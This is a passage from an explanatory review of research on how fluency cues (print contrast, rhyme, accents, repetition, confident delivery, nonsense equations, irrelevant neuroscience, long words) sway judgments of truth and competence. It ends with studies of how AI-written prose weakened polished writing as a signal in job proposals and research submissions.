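The effect of print colour on whether statements seem true varies between studies, even when participants have not been trained. Silva and colleagues list a *d* of 0.13 for Reber and Schwarz, about 0.12 for a 2006 study in which the main effects were not significant, and 0.51 for a 2008 study by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke. Unkelbach's figures were higher, from 1.09 to 1.65, but he measured them after teaching people that colour was informative, so they show how quickly people can learn a cue rather than how strongly clear print persuades an ordinary reader.

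Hansen and colleagues thought that easy-to-read statements seem truer when their ease is surprising. If every statement is easy to read, the ease is unremarkable, but an easy statement after several hard ones stands out and seems to need an explanation. The idea came from memory research in which Whittlesea and Williams showed people real words, pronounceable made-up words such as HENSION, and hard-to-pronounce ones such as STOFWUS. People most often mistook the pronounceable made-up words for items they had seen earlier, even though real words were easier to read. They expected real words to be easy, so only the pronounceable made-up words surprised them. Hansen and colleagues reported a similar effect on belief when text switched from low to high contrast.

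Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the effect of colour contrast on how true statements seem in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row had high or low contrast, and in one condition they asked people to calibrate their screen colours first. Neither contrast nor a sudden switch in contrast affected how true the statements seemed. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so screens that hid the difference in contrast can't fully explain the failure. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

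The original theory could still be correct, because it requires a feeling of ease that people can misread, and faster reading shows only that the statements were easier to process, not that anyone noticed. Still, a cue that disappears when people read on their own computers is unlikely to determine many judgments outside the laboratory.

These results fit the referential theory well, since contrast adds no links between ideas, but they don't prove it. According to the 2026 meta-analysis, colour and repetition shouldn't be compared directly unless both produce the same amount of felt ease. In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, people judged repeated statements about 700 milliseconds faster than new ones, but high-contrast statements only about 280 milliseconds faster than faint ones, which suggests that the amounts differ. Colour may persuade people less simply because it reduces their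 effort less.

### Rhymes and foreign accents

Clear audio and a familiar accent can also make a sentence easier to process, as can readable handwriting and fonts, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021). Needlessly complex wording makes it harder to process.

In 2000, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked people to rate how accurately little-known sayings described human behaviour, after changing a word in some of them to remove the rhyme. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks." The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, which fits the idea that they had been mistaking one for the other.

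Besides making a saying easier to take in, though, rhyme makes it more pleasant and perhaps more like inherited wisdom, and either could make it more convincing. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) later found that rhyming advertising slogans could seem more trustworthy than versions without a rhyme, though not in every comparison. Their study extends the idea to slogans but doesn't repeat the original experiment, so there is still much less evidence for the effect of rhyme than for the effect of repetition.

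Studies of accents have conflicting results. Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010 that people found trivia such as "Ants don't sleep" less believable when the speaker had a foreign accent. They told listeners that the speakers were only reciting statements written by someone else, so distrust of the speakers' knowledge should not have mattered. Listeners who learned that the accent might affect their judgment could correct for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

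Souza and Markman reached the opposite conclusion in their 2013 conference paper, *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments*. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) then found that hearing more of an accent made people more willing to believe speakers who had it, as one would expect if people doubted accented speech because it was harder to understand. Even if the effect is real, it may be too small or too dependent on the accent and the listener to appear in every study. Prejudice against an accent can also affect people's judgments, however carefully researchers explain who wrote the sentences.

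### What if people know better?

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that reading a false statement once made people more likely to believe it later, even if they knew the correct answer. One statement called the short pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari, and reading it had this effect even on people who could correctly name the kilt when asked. The finding challenged a long-held assumption among researchers that repetition makes claims more believable only when people can't check them against their own knowledge.

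Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which people consult ease first and their knowledge only if they are not relying on ease. The alternative is that people try to use their knowledge first and fall back on ease when nothing comes to mind. Let *K* be the chance of retrieving the right answer, *F* the chance that a repeated statement's ease leads a person to accept it, and *G* the chance of guessing "true". The chance of accepting a repeated false statement is then

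ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

knowledge first: (1 − *K*)(*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*)

In an invented case, *K* is 80%, *F* is 20%, *G* is 50% and, for simplicity, ease plays no part in judging new statements. The person accepts a new falsehood 10% of the time. Repetition raises this to 28% if ease comes first, but only to 12% if knowledge comes first. So the order of the two steps determines whether repetition seriously misleads people who know the subject or has only a small effect on them.

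*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) compared the two models. They did about equally well on existing data, so earlier results had not established that ease comes first. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the models apart, strongly supported the one in which knowledge comes first.

On this evidence, knowledge protects people when they retrieve it, but they don't always retrieve it. A person may know what a kilt is and still accept the sentence because she is reading quickly. The dispute makes no difference for someone who knows nothing about the subject, because with *K* at zero both models predict that repetition raises acceptance from 50% to 60%.

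Repeating a statement usually makes it more believable, but Ye and colleagues note that this has not reliably held for extremely implausible statements or for headlines written as questions.

### What accuracy instructions do

The simplest remedy is to have people rate whether a statement is true when they first see it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, this reduced the later effect of repetition from at least about 0.4 to 0.10, which was not clearly different from zero.

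The benefit seems to fade after about two days, however, and its cause is unclear. Ye and colleagues suggest that rating a statement prompts people to search their memory for relevant knowledge. But most studies used statements that participants were unlikely to know about, so they can't have had much knowledge to find. People may instead remember their first rating and stick to it. That would make the effect of repetition look smaller without making anyone's judgments more accurate, because a person who wrongly believed a statement the first time would keep believing it.

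General warnings that some statements may be false do much less. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final judgments made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.37). One reviewer cited an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which only the early warning worked. The averages point in the same direction but are too imprecise to confirm this finding. Paying people for accuracy has not removed the effect either.

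Information about particular statements can have a larger effect, depending on its form. These figures are for statements that were false or that the researchers presented as false.

| How people learned that a statement was false | Number of effects | Later effect of repetition (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after all the statements | 7 | −0.90 |
| Correction straight after each judgment | 2 | −0.58 |
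| A source they knew to be unreliable | 16 | −0.21 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 10 | 0.01 |
| A label attached to the statement | 5 | 0.27 |

A negative figure means people found the repeated statements less believable than new ones. The main article reports larger reductions for most of these because it gives the difference from unmarked statements as if it were the effect itself. There are few effects, and the weak result for labels combines different kinds of label. In one study, labelling a story as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact, while labelling it simply "false" eliminated the effect.

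Knowing that a source is unreliable protects people less than the table may suggest, because they have to remember who said what. In an experiment by Begg and colleagues in 1992, participants learned that one voice made only false statements and another made only true ones. They still later judged statements from the first voice true more often than statements they had never heard. The average over 16 such effects is less discouraging, but someone who reads a rumour on an unreliable website and hears it again from a friend a month later may remember the rumour but not the reason to doubt it.

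## A lecture by an actor and a meaningless equation

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor they called Dr. Fox lectured to educated professionals on a subject he knew nothing about. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is irrelevant, contradictory or meaningless.

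According to Armstrong (1980), the actor looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and the researchers gave him an impressive but invented biography. His talk, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", was full of double talk, false logic, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. It lasted an hour, with another 30 minutes for discussion. Over three occasions, 55 people heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and administrators. They described the lecture as clear and stimulating in a questionnaire afterwards, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

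The experiment had no comparison lecture, so it can't show how much the actor's manner contributed. The same audiences might have liked a real lecture on game theory much more, or an equally empty one from a dull speaker just as much. The biography may also have contributed, because people who think they are listening to an eminent expert have reason to blame themselves when they can't follow him. Although the listeners were well educated, mathematics was not their field, so an audience of game theorists would have been a better test of whether expertise protects people from being misled.

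### Enjoying a lecture and learning from it

Ware and Reed Williams later ran a controlled version, varying both how much the lecture covered and how "seductive" its delivery was. According to the abstract in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-question test on it. They rated the seductive lectures higher, but they also learned more from them. Coats and Smidchens had earlier found a similar result when lecturers delivered a fixed script with more or less gesture and vocal expression. A lively manner was therefore a partly valid cue, perhaps because it kept students listening.

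When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more material. When it was seductive, the amount of material made no difference to their ratings, although students generally scored lower on the test after lectures that covered less.

Naftulin and colleagues claimed that their speaker could make people believe they had learned something significant. Peer and Babad tested this in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* by showing the original video to new audiences in 2014 and also asking them how much they had learned. Students in every sample enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture* therefore lists the replication as mixed.

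The extra question may itself have helped, because someone who has to say how much she learned from Dr. Fox will probably try to remember a single point he made and fail. She could call his talk stimulating without trying to remember any of it.

### The same script, delivered smoothly or haltingly

Dr. Fox's lecture had no content to learn, but in 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested whether delivery affects how much students think they have learned from a real explanation. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor explained the same scientific concept. In one, she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. When tested, however, they did not remember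 significantly more than the others.

BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that the lecture was a very short video. In a real course, a halting lecturer might do harm that this experiment could not detect, because bored students let their minds wander or stop attending.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture. The fluent instructor again got better ratings, but students who watched her were not more confident overall about what they had learned, and test scores did not differ consistently. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, did find the original pattern of greater confidence without greater learning. Wilford, Kurpad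 and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, concluded that fluent delivery can improve both. The most consistent result is that students rate a fluent instructor more highly. If they also feel that they have learned more, whether they are right probably depends on the lecture.

BPS Research Digest also passes on the advice that students should ask whether they could explain the material clearly themselves, rather than whether it seemed clear when someone else explained it. Like Peer and Babad's question, this makes people check what they remember.

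### An equation that means nothing

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) on 200 Americans with a master's degree or a doctorate, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each read the abstracts of two published studies and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

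Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, presenting an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the untouched abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so a general preference for one topic would roughly cancel out. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the averages and spreads he reports.

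| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |

The equation helped only among people whose training had probably included little mathematics. The gain corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3 for the humanities and social science group and about 0.6 for the last group. Too few participants had medical degrees to say much about them.

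General experience of research did not protect them. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. General musical training was not enough in the brass band study either. Eriksson notes that people with science degrees differ from others in more than their mathematical training, so the experiment doesn't prove that this training made the difference.

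Even the scientists and mathematicians did not clearly rate the abstract lower for including the equation, although it was meaningless in context. They may have assumed that the full paper explained it, since abstracts often mention analyses they have no room to describe. The added sentence also claimed that the researchers had developed a model, which would be extra work. Eriksson did not test a version that mentioned a model without giving an equation, so part of the effect may have come from the claim about the model.

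How much weight an equation deserves is also unclear. If papers with equations tend to be better in a reader's field, a reader who can't follow the mathematics might be right to give a paper a few extra points for including an equation. Eriksson measured how much the equation affected readers' ratings (its cue weight), but not how well it predicts a paper's quality (its cue validity).

### Explanations with added neuroscience

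Deena Weisberg and colleagues had earlier run a similar test using explanations of human behaviour, and their participants included experts who could recognise the added material as irrelevant. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which merely restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge.

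*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* explains that such additions are irrelevant because they mostly restate the description in neuroscience terms. The frontal lobe sentence adds a location in the brain but doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that the 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. It also made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The students' result suggests that some training in a subject may not be enough to prevent this effect.

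*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports later work in which the effect did not depend on the length of the explanation or on neuroscientific jargon. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a test in which people compared good and bad explanations directly. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

Väth and colleagues also review how well the effect has held up. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a small but clear effect among laypeople. In their own online study, Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, whose expertise ranged from level 0 (no high-school diploma) to level 5 (postdoctoral researchers, lecturers and professors in neuroscience or related fields). The effect of adding neuroscience depended strongly on expertise. In their fitted model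 it is

change in log-odds of a higher rating = 0.326 − 0.446 × (*L* − 2.22) / 1.45

where *L* is the level of expertise. For someone with only a high-school diploma (*L* = 1), this gives 0.70, which means that the neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating. Replacing a bad explanation with a good one also doubled them. So, for these readers, an irrelevant sentence about the brain counted for as much as the difference between an explanation and a restatement.

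The bonus disappears slightly above level 3, a degree in natural sciences. At level 5 it becomes a penalty that cuts the odds by about 40%. These figures are approximate because they come from a model in which the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, and because only 84 participants were at the two highest levels.

Even the experts were not very good at judging the explanations. Väth and colleagues expected experts to distinguish good explanations from bad ones more sharply than other people did, but found no clear evidence that they did. Some experts gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only restated the result. Knowing neuroscience seems to have helped people discount irrelevant neuroscience, but without making them much better at noticing when an explanation was empty.

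The choice of example matters too. Väth and colleagues had used the "curse of knowledge" item for years in a class for biology and biochemistry students. Across 887 students, the good explanation scored 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2 by itself but only 0.28 with the neuroscience, the opposite of the general effect. Online participants with a similar education reacted similarly to this item, so the item is probably the reason. Results also varied so much between classes that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

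A broader version of the idea has weaker support. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer explanations with irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists one replication, a student project that found no such effect. But the project also did not clearly find that people preferred good explanations to bad ones, so it may have been too imprecise to detect much.

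### Pictures of brains

David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that people judged the reasoning in a science article to be better when the article included a brain image. The claim became popular, and lawyers worried about what it meant for juries.

The effect of brain images has not replicated well. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and concluded from the combined data that a brain image had little or no influence. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites other failures to replicate the effect, including work by Farah and Hook and by Gruber and Dickerson.

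The results for neuroscience sentences and pictures may differ because a sentence, unlike a picture next to an article, can be mistaken for a reason. "Because of the frontal lobe circuitry" has the form of an explanation, and a reader who wants to know why something happens may accept it as one. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two lines of research used different materials and addressed different questions.

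### Long words that make a writer seem less intelligent

People who make their writing needlessly difficult often do it to impress. When Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found that this strategy tended to backfire.

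In Oppenheimer's first experiment, students read an extract from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. For the most complex version, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective he could with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. This lowered the average rating from 0.67 to −2.1, on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). Replacing only a third of the words gave a rating in between.

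A thesaurus can produce awkward or slightly wrong words, so the complex essays may have been worse for that reason. Oppenheimer therefore took a wordy sociology abstract and replaced its long words with shorter ones. Mechanical substitution should have harmed this text too, but readers thought the simplified version's author was more intelligent. In other experiments he used two published translations of the same passage by Descartes, or kept the words the same and changed how easy they were to read.

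| Change | Students | Easier version | Harder version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer words in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
| Translations of Descartes, named as author | 39 in total | 6.5 | 5.6 | .06 for both |
| Translations of Descartes, author unnamed | – | 4.7 | 4.0 | – |
| Shorter words in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| Ordinary or hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
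| Normal or faint, streaky printing | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

Except in the first row, the ratings are of the author's intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the chance of a result at least this strong if the change made no difference, recalculated from Oppenheimer's test statistics without assuming in advance which version would do better. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this chance is below .05.

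By that standard, the four results against difficult text are all borderline or worse. Oppenheimer describes them all as significant, but the font experiment's result relies on a one-sided test, and the main test he reports for the first experiment is a mistake. A simpler measure from that first experiment, the correlation between complexity and ratings, just passes. Four weak results in the same direction are better evidence than one, as long as nobody left failed experiments unpublished. There seems to be no published direct replication of the set, so the advice to avoid long words rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests.

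In the Descartes experiment, telling readers that Descartes was the author raised their ratings of his intelligence by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the easier translation did. Dr. Fox's invented biography may similarly have mattered more than his delivery.

The last experiment gave the opposite result to the others. Students thought the author was more intelligent when the text came from a printer low on toner. Oppenheimer suggests that readers saw why the text was hard to read, knew this was not the author's fault, and overcorrected. The experiment had only 27 students, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

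### When difficulty impresses

Oppenheimer's results seem to contradict Eriksson's, since an equation that nobody can understand is about as difficult as writing gets. One likely reason they differ is that Oppenheimer's readers could tell the difficulty was needless, while Eriksson's could not. A Stanford student who reads an inflated application essay can work out what it means and see that the writer could have said it more simply. A reader with a humanities degree can't do this with an equation. If she assumes that researchers write as simply as their subject allows, she may well conclude that the research is sophisticated.

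Armstrong's own study supports this explanation. He had 32 university teachers rate versions of passages from management journals that differed in how hard they were to read but not in content. The teachers judged the research more competent when the writing was harder to read. Management professors expect difficult writing in their journals and may take it as a sign that the author belongs there. Oppenheimer warned that experts might react differently from his students, because experts find jargon easier to read and may think less of a writer who avoids it.

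The answer also depends on which quality readers are judging. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) had 274 Americans read summaries of scientific papers, either the published ones or simpler ones written by the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy when the summary was simple, but less intelligent. The intelligence result contradicts Oppenheimer's. The two kinds of summary had different authors and may have differed in more than simplicity, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of long words. But it suggests that writing plainly can make a scientist seem more trustworthy and a little less intelligent.

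Long words can be a valid cue to ability. Oppenheimer cites research by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have better exam grades. His own readers counted long words against the writer, but he had used a thesaurus to replace words that were already adequate. Someone with a large vocabulary may instead use a long word because it is the most precise one.

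Clear writing can mislead readers as well. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews studies of the *easiness effect*, in which non-experts find a text about science more credible when it is easier to understand. Readers of easier texts also felt more confident judging the claims themselves and, in several studies, were less inclined to consult an expert. A simple summary of a medical trial can help a patient understand the findings without helping her judge whether the trial was sound.

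## Job applications and research papers since AI made polished prose cheap

Good writing used to take ability or effort, so readers who could not check a writer's claims could still learn something about the writer from the prose. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce polished prose in seconds. Job applications and research papers are the best places to study how this changed the value of polished prose as a cue of competence, because researchers have large collections of both from before and after the release.

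### Why a signal has to cost something

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a cue can stay informative even when everyone wants to display it. In his main example, education, an employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see whether they have a degree. If able people find studying easier, a degree may be worth the effort only for them, in which case it shows that they are able even if they learned nothing useful for the job. Economists call this *costly signalling*.

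The same reasoning applies to cover letters. In an invented example, half the applicants for a job are skilled. Employers believe that only skilled people write letters tailored to the job, so such a letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $40. Applicants value their time at $20 an hour. A skilled applicant can write the letter in an hour, but an unskilled one needs four, because he has to look up what the job involves.

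| | Skilled applicant | Unskilled applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a tailored letter | $40 | $40 |
| Cost without AI | $20 | $80 |
| Cost with AI (three minutes) | $1 | $1 |

Without AI, an unskilled applicant would lose $40 by writing a tailored letter, so only skilled applicants write one, and an employer who hires one of them always gets a skilled worker. With AI, everyone sends a tailored letter, and the employer gets a skilled worker half the time, the same as by picking at random. Once employers notice this, applicants no longer earn $40 by sending the letter.

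The signal depends on the letter costing one applicant more than the other. If AI had only cut everyone's writing time to a tenth, the letter would cost them $2 and $8. Both would send it, but the employer could separate them again by asking for something ten times as demanding. When the tool takes three minutes for either applicant, asking for a longer or more elegant letter doesn't help.

### Proposals for coding jobs

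Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied whether written applications worked this way on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted the job by having a language model answer nine questions about it, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions covered tailoring, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. They counted the tailoring questions double and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. They treated a proposal as copied if it differed by less than 4% from another by the same freelancer, and set its tailoring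 marks to zero. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a person's by no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

They then estimated how much a higher score improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job, allowing for price, reputation, country and speed of response. They expressed the result as the price cut that would have helped the freelancer as much. The values per point in the table are calculated from their estimates.

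| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value to employers of one more point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Value of one more standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion, per point | +1.7 percentage points | −0.01 percentage points |

Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value employers placed on tailored applications fell by about 42% after language models arrived, allowing for the wider spread of scores in the later period. Their abstract describes a starker change, stating that employers were willing to pay a lot for tailoring before language models "but not after". Employers still gave some weight to tailoring after it had stopped predicting whether the freelancer they hired would do the job well.

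That last finding comes from only 1,659 hires, and its margin of error runs from about −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points per point. So tailoring may still have a little validity, but far less than before. The figures also cover only people who got the job. People hired despite a poor proposal probably had some other strength, which would make proposals in both periods look less informative than they were.

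The change probably happened because tailoring used to reflect how much time a freelancer had spent on a proposal. The average was only a minute and a half, including reading the job description, but when the same person took longer, the score went up. People who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with five stars, and this link was almost as strong in 2024. But employers can't see how long an applicant took, and in proposals written with the website's own AI tool, more time went with lower scores. Freelancers who take trouble still do better work, but employers can no longer identify them from their proposals.

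### Who would gain and lose jobs

The website's records don't include a measure of each freelancer's ability, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT. They assumed that more able freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They then simulated a market without proposals, in which employers choose by price and visible characteristics such as reputation.

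In this simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The chances of being hired fall most, by 24%, for able people who need a high price to make a job worthwhile. Visible characteristics do little to protect them, because those characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Abler people also tend to have higher costs, so an employer who chooses by price tends to choose someone less able. Average pay falls by 5%, which roughly makes up for the employers' worse choices.

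These predictions are for a more extreme change than Galdin and Silbert observed, since real employers still gave proposals more than half their former weight. They also depend on the model's estimates of ability, which nobody has checked against an independent test. In the real market, the share of posted jobs that led to a hire and the completion rate were 97% and 99% of their earlier levels, respectively. The average winning bid fell by 4.6%, close to the simulated figure, but applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which could lower prices by itself. The steady completion rate also doesn't prove that employers chose as well as before, because AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

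### When AI makes a letter more informative

A tool that makes everyone's letters less useful can still help an individual applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of the same website, found that access to the AI tool made freelancers' letters match job descriptions more closely and raised their chances of hearing back. Those who had previously written the worst letters improved most.

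Whether readers lose information depends on whom AI helps. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

where the boost varies from person to person. Everyone chooses the same effort in their model, so effort doesn't help the reader tell people apart. The share of the variation in expertise that a reader can recover from the pitch is then

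(*V* + *C*)² ÷ [*V* × (*V* + *B* + 2*C* + *N*)]

where *V*, *B* and *N* are the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and *C* is the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI. Suppose *V* and *N* are both 1, and *B* is 0.25 once AI arrives.

| Who gains most from AI | *C* | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 50% |
| Gains unrelated to expertise | 0 | 44% |
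| Less expert people | −0.25 | 32% |
| Experts | 0.25 | 57% |

If AI improved every pitch by exactly the same amount, *B* and *C* would both be zero and the reader could still recover 50%, because she could simply mark everyone down equally. Uneven gains do the damage, except when they go mainly to experts. (They can also help if they go so heavily to non-experts that a better pitch becomes a sign of less expertise, and the reader knows it.)

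Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs, whose real expertise they knew, write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged how expert the writers were. More than 1,100 people took part, according to Columbia Business School. ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%, so the pitches became less reliable as a guide to expertise but were still useful.

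For people from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT made the judgments *more* accurate, because it improved experts' pitches more than other people's. This may be because AI can help experts express knowledge that their poor English would hide, while non-experts have less knowledge to express.

### Complex prose in research papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar loss of information in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives covering the natural and social sciences.

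To find the papers written with AI, they had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. If a later abstract's vocabulary was closer to the rewritten ones, they counted the paper as AI-assisted. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, turned upside down. The standard formula is

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

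Raising the average from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word lowers the score by about 17 points, as much as making every sentence 17 words longer. The formula measures the length of words and sentences rather than polish, so a clear, elegant abstract and a clumsy one can get the same score.

Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of a paper's quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, which agrees with earlier research, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

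Both groups of papers date from 2023 or later, so comparing them doesn't show how the cue changed over time. Complexity may also mean something different in each group. AI tends to make prose more complex, so the most complex AI-assisted papers are probably the ones whose authors left most of the writing to AI. The reversal could then mean that authors who rely heavily on AI produce weaker papers, regardless of how complex the prose is.

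Detection errors could also produce part of the reversal. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used word frequencies to estimate how common AI-modified text was across whole collections, where random errors about single papers largely cancel out, but Kusumegi and colleagues had to classify each paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI in research, warns that detectors wrongly flag formal, heavily edited or non-native prose, and adds that major venues now tend to ask authors to declare AI use instead. If these errors affected Kusumegi and colleagues' classification, their "AI-assisted" group would include complex papers written without AI by people working in a second language, who may face more rejections for other reasons.

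Publication is also a weak measure of quality. A paper posted in spring 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review. A more serious problem is that referees read the prose as well as the results. The management professors in Armstrong's study thought research was more competent when it was harder to read, so complex papers may have done well partly because referees liked complexity. As with the music juries, when a cue influences the people whose decisions are used to measure quality, it will look valid even if it has little to do with substance.

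### What editors saw

A journal's files avoid some of these problems because they include rejected papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
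|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, but papers with heavily AI-generated abstracts did much worse. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly judged these papers as weak without recognising the writing as AI-generated. When they compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a significant effect on the decision. This suggests that authors who relied heavily on AI tended to submit weaker papers anyway, and that AI didn't make good papers bad.

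Gartenberg and colleagues used the same reading-ease formula as Kusumegi and colleagues, but they treat a low score as *bad* writing. By that measure, writing got worse after ChatGPT. Yet the editors seem never to have given readability much weight. An abstract one standard deviation easier to read was only two or three percentage points less likely to be rejected without review. Editors can read the research itself, while employers on Freelancer.com have to guess about work that nobody has done yet. This is probably why polished prose matters less to the editors, though they now have 42% more submissions to get through.

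Studies of published papers are more favourable. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers were cited early on at least as often as others and appeared, on average, in journals with higher impact factors. But published papers have already passed peer review, so this result can't show how many weak ones editors rejected. The comparison is also getting harder to make because using AI no longer sets an author apart in biomedicine, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates.

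### Able researchers who write poor English

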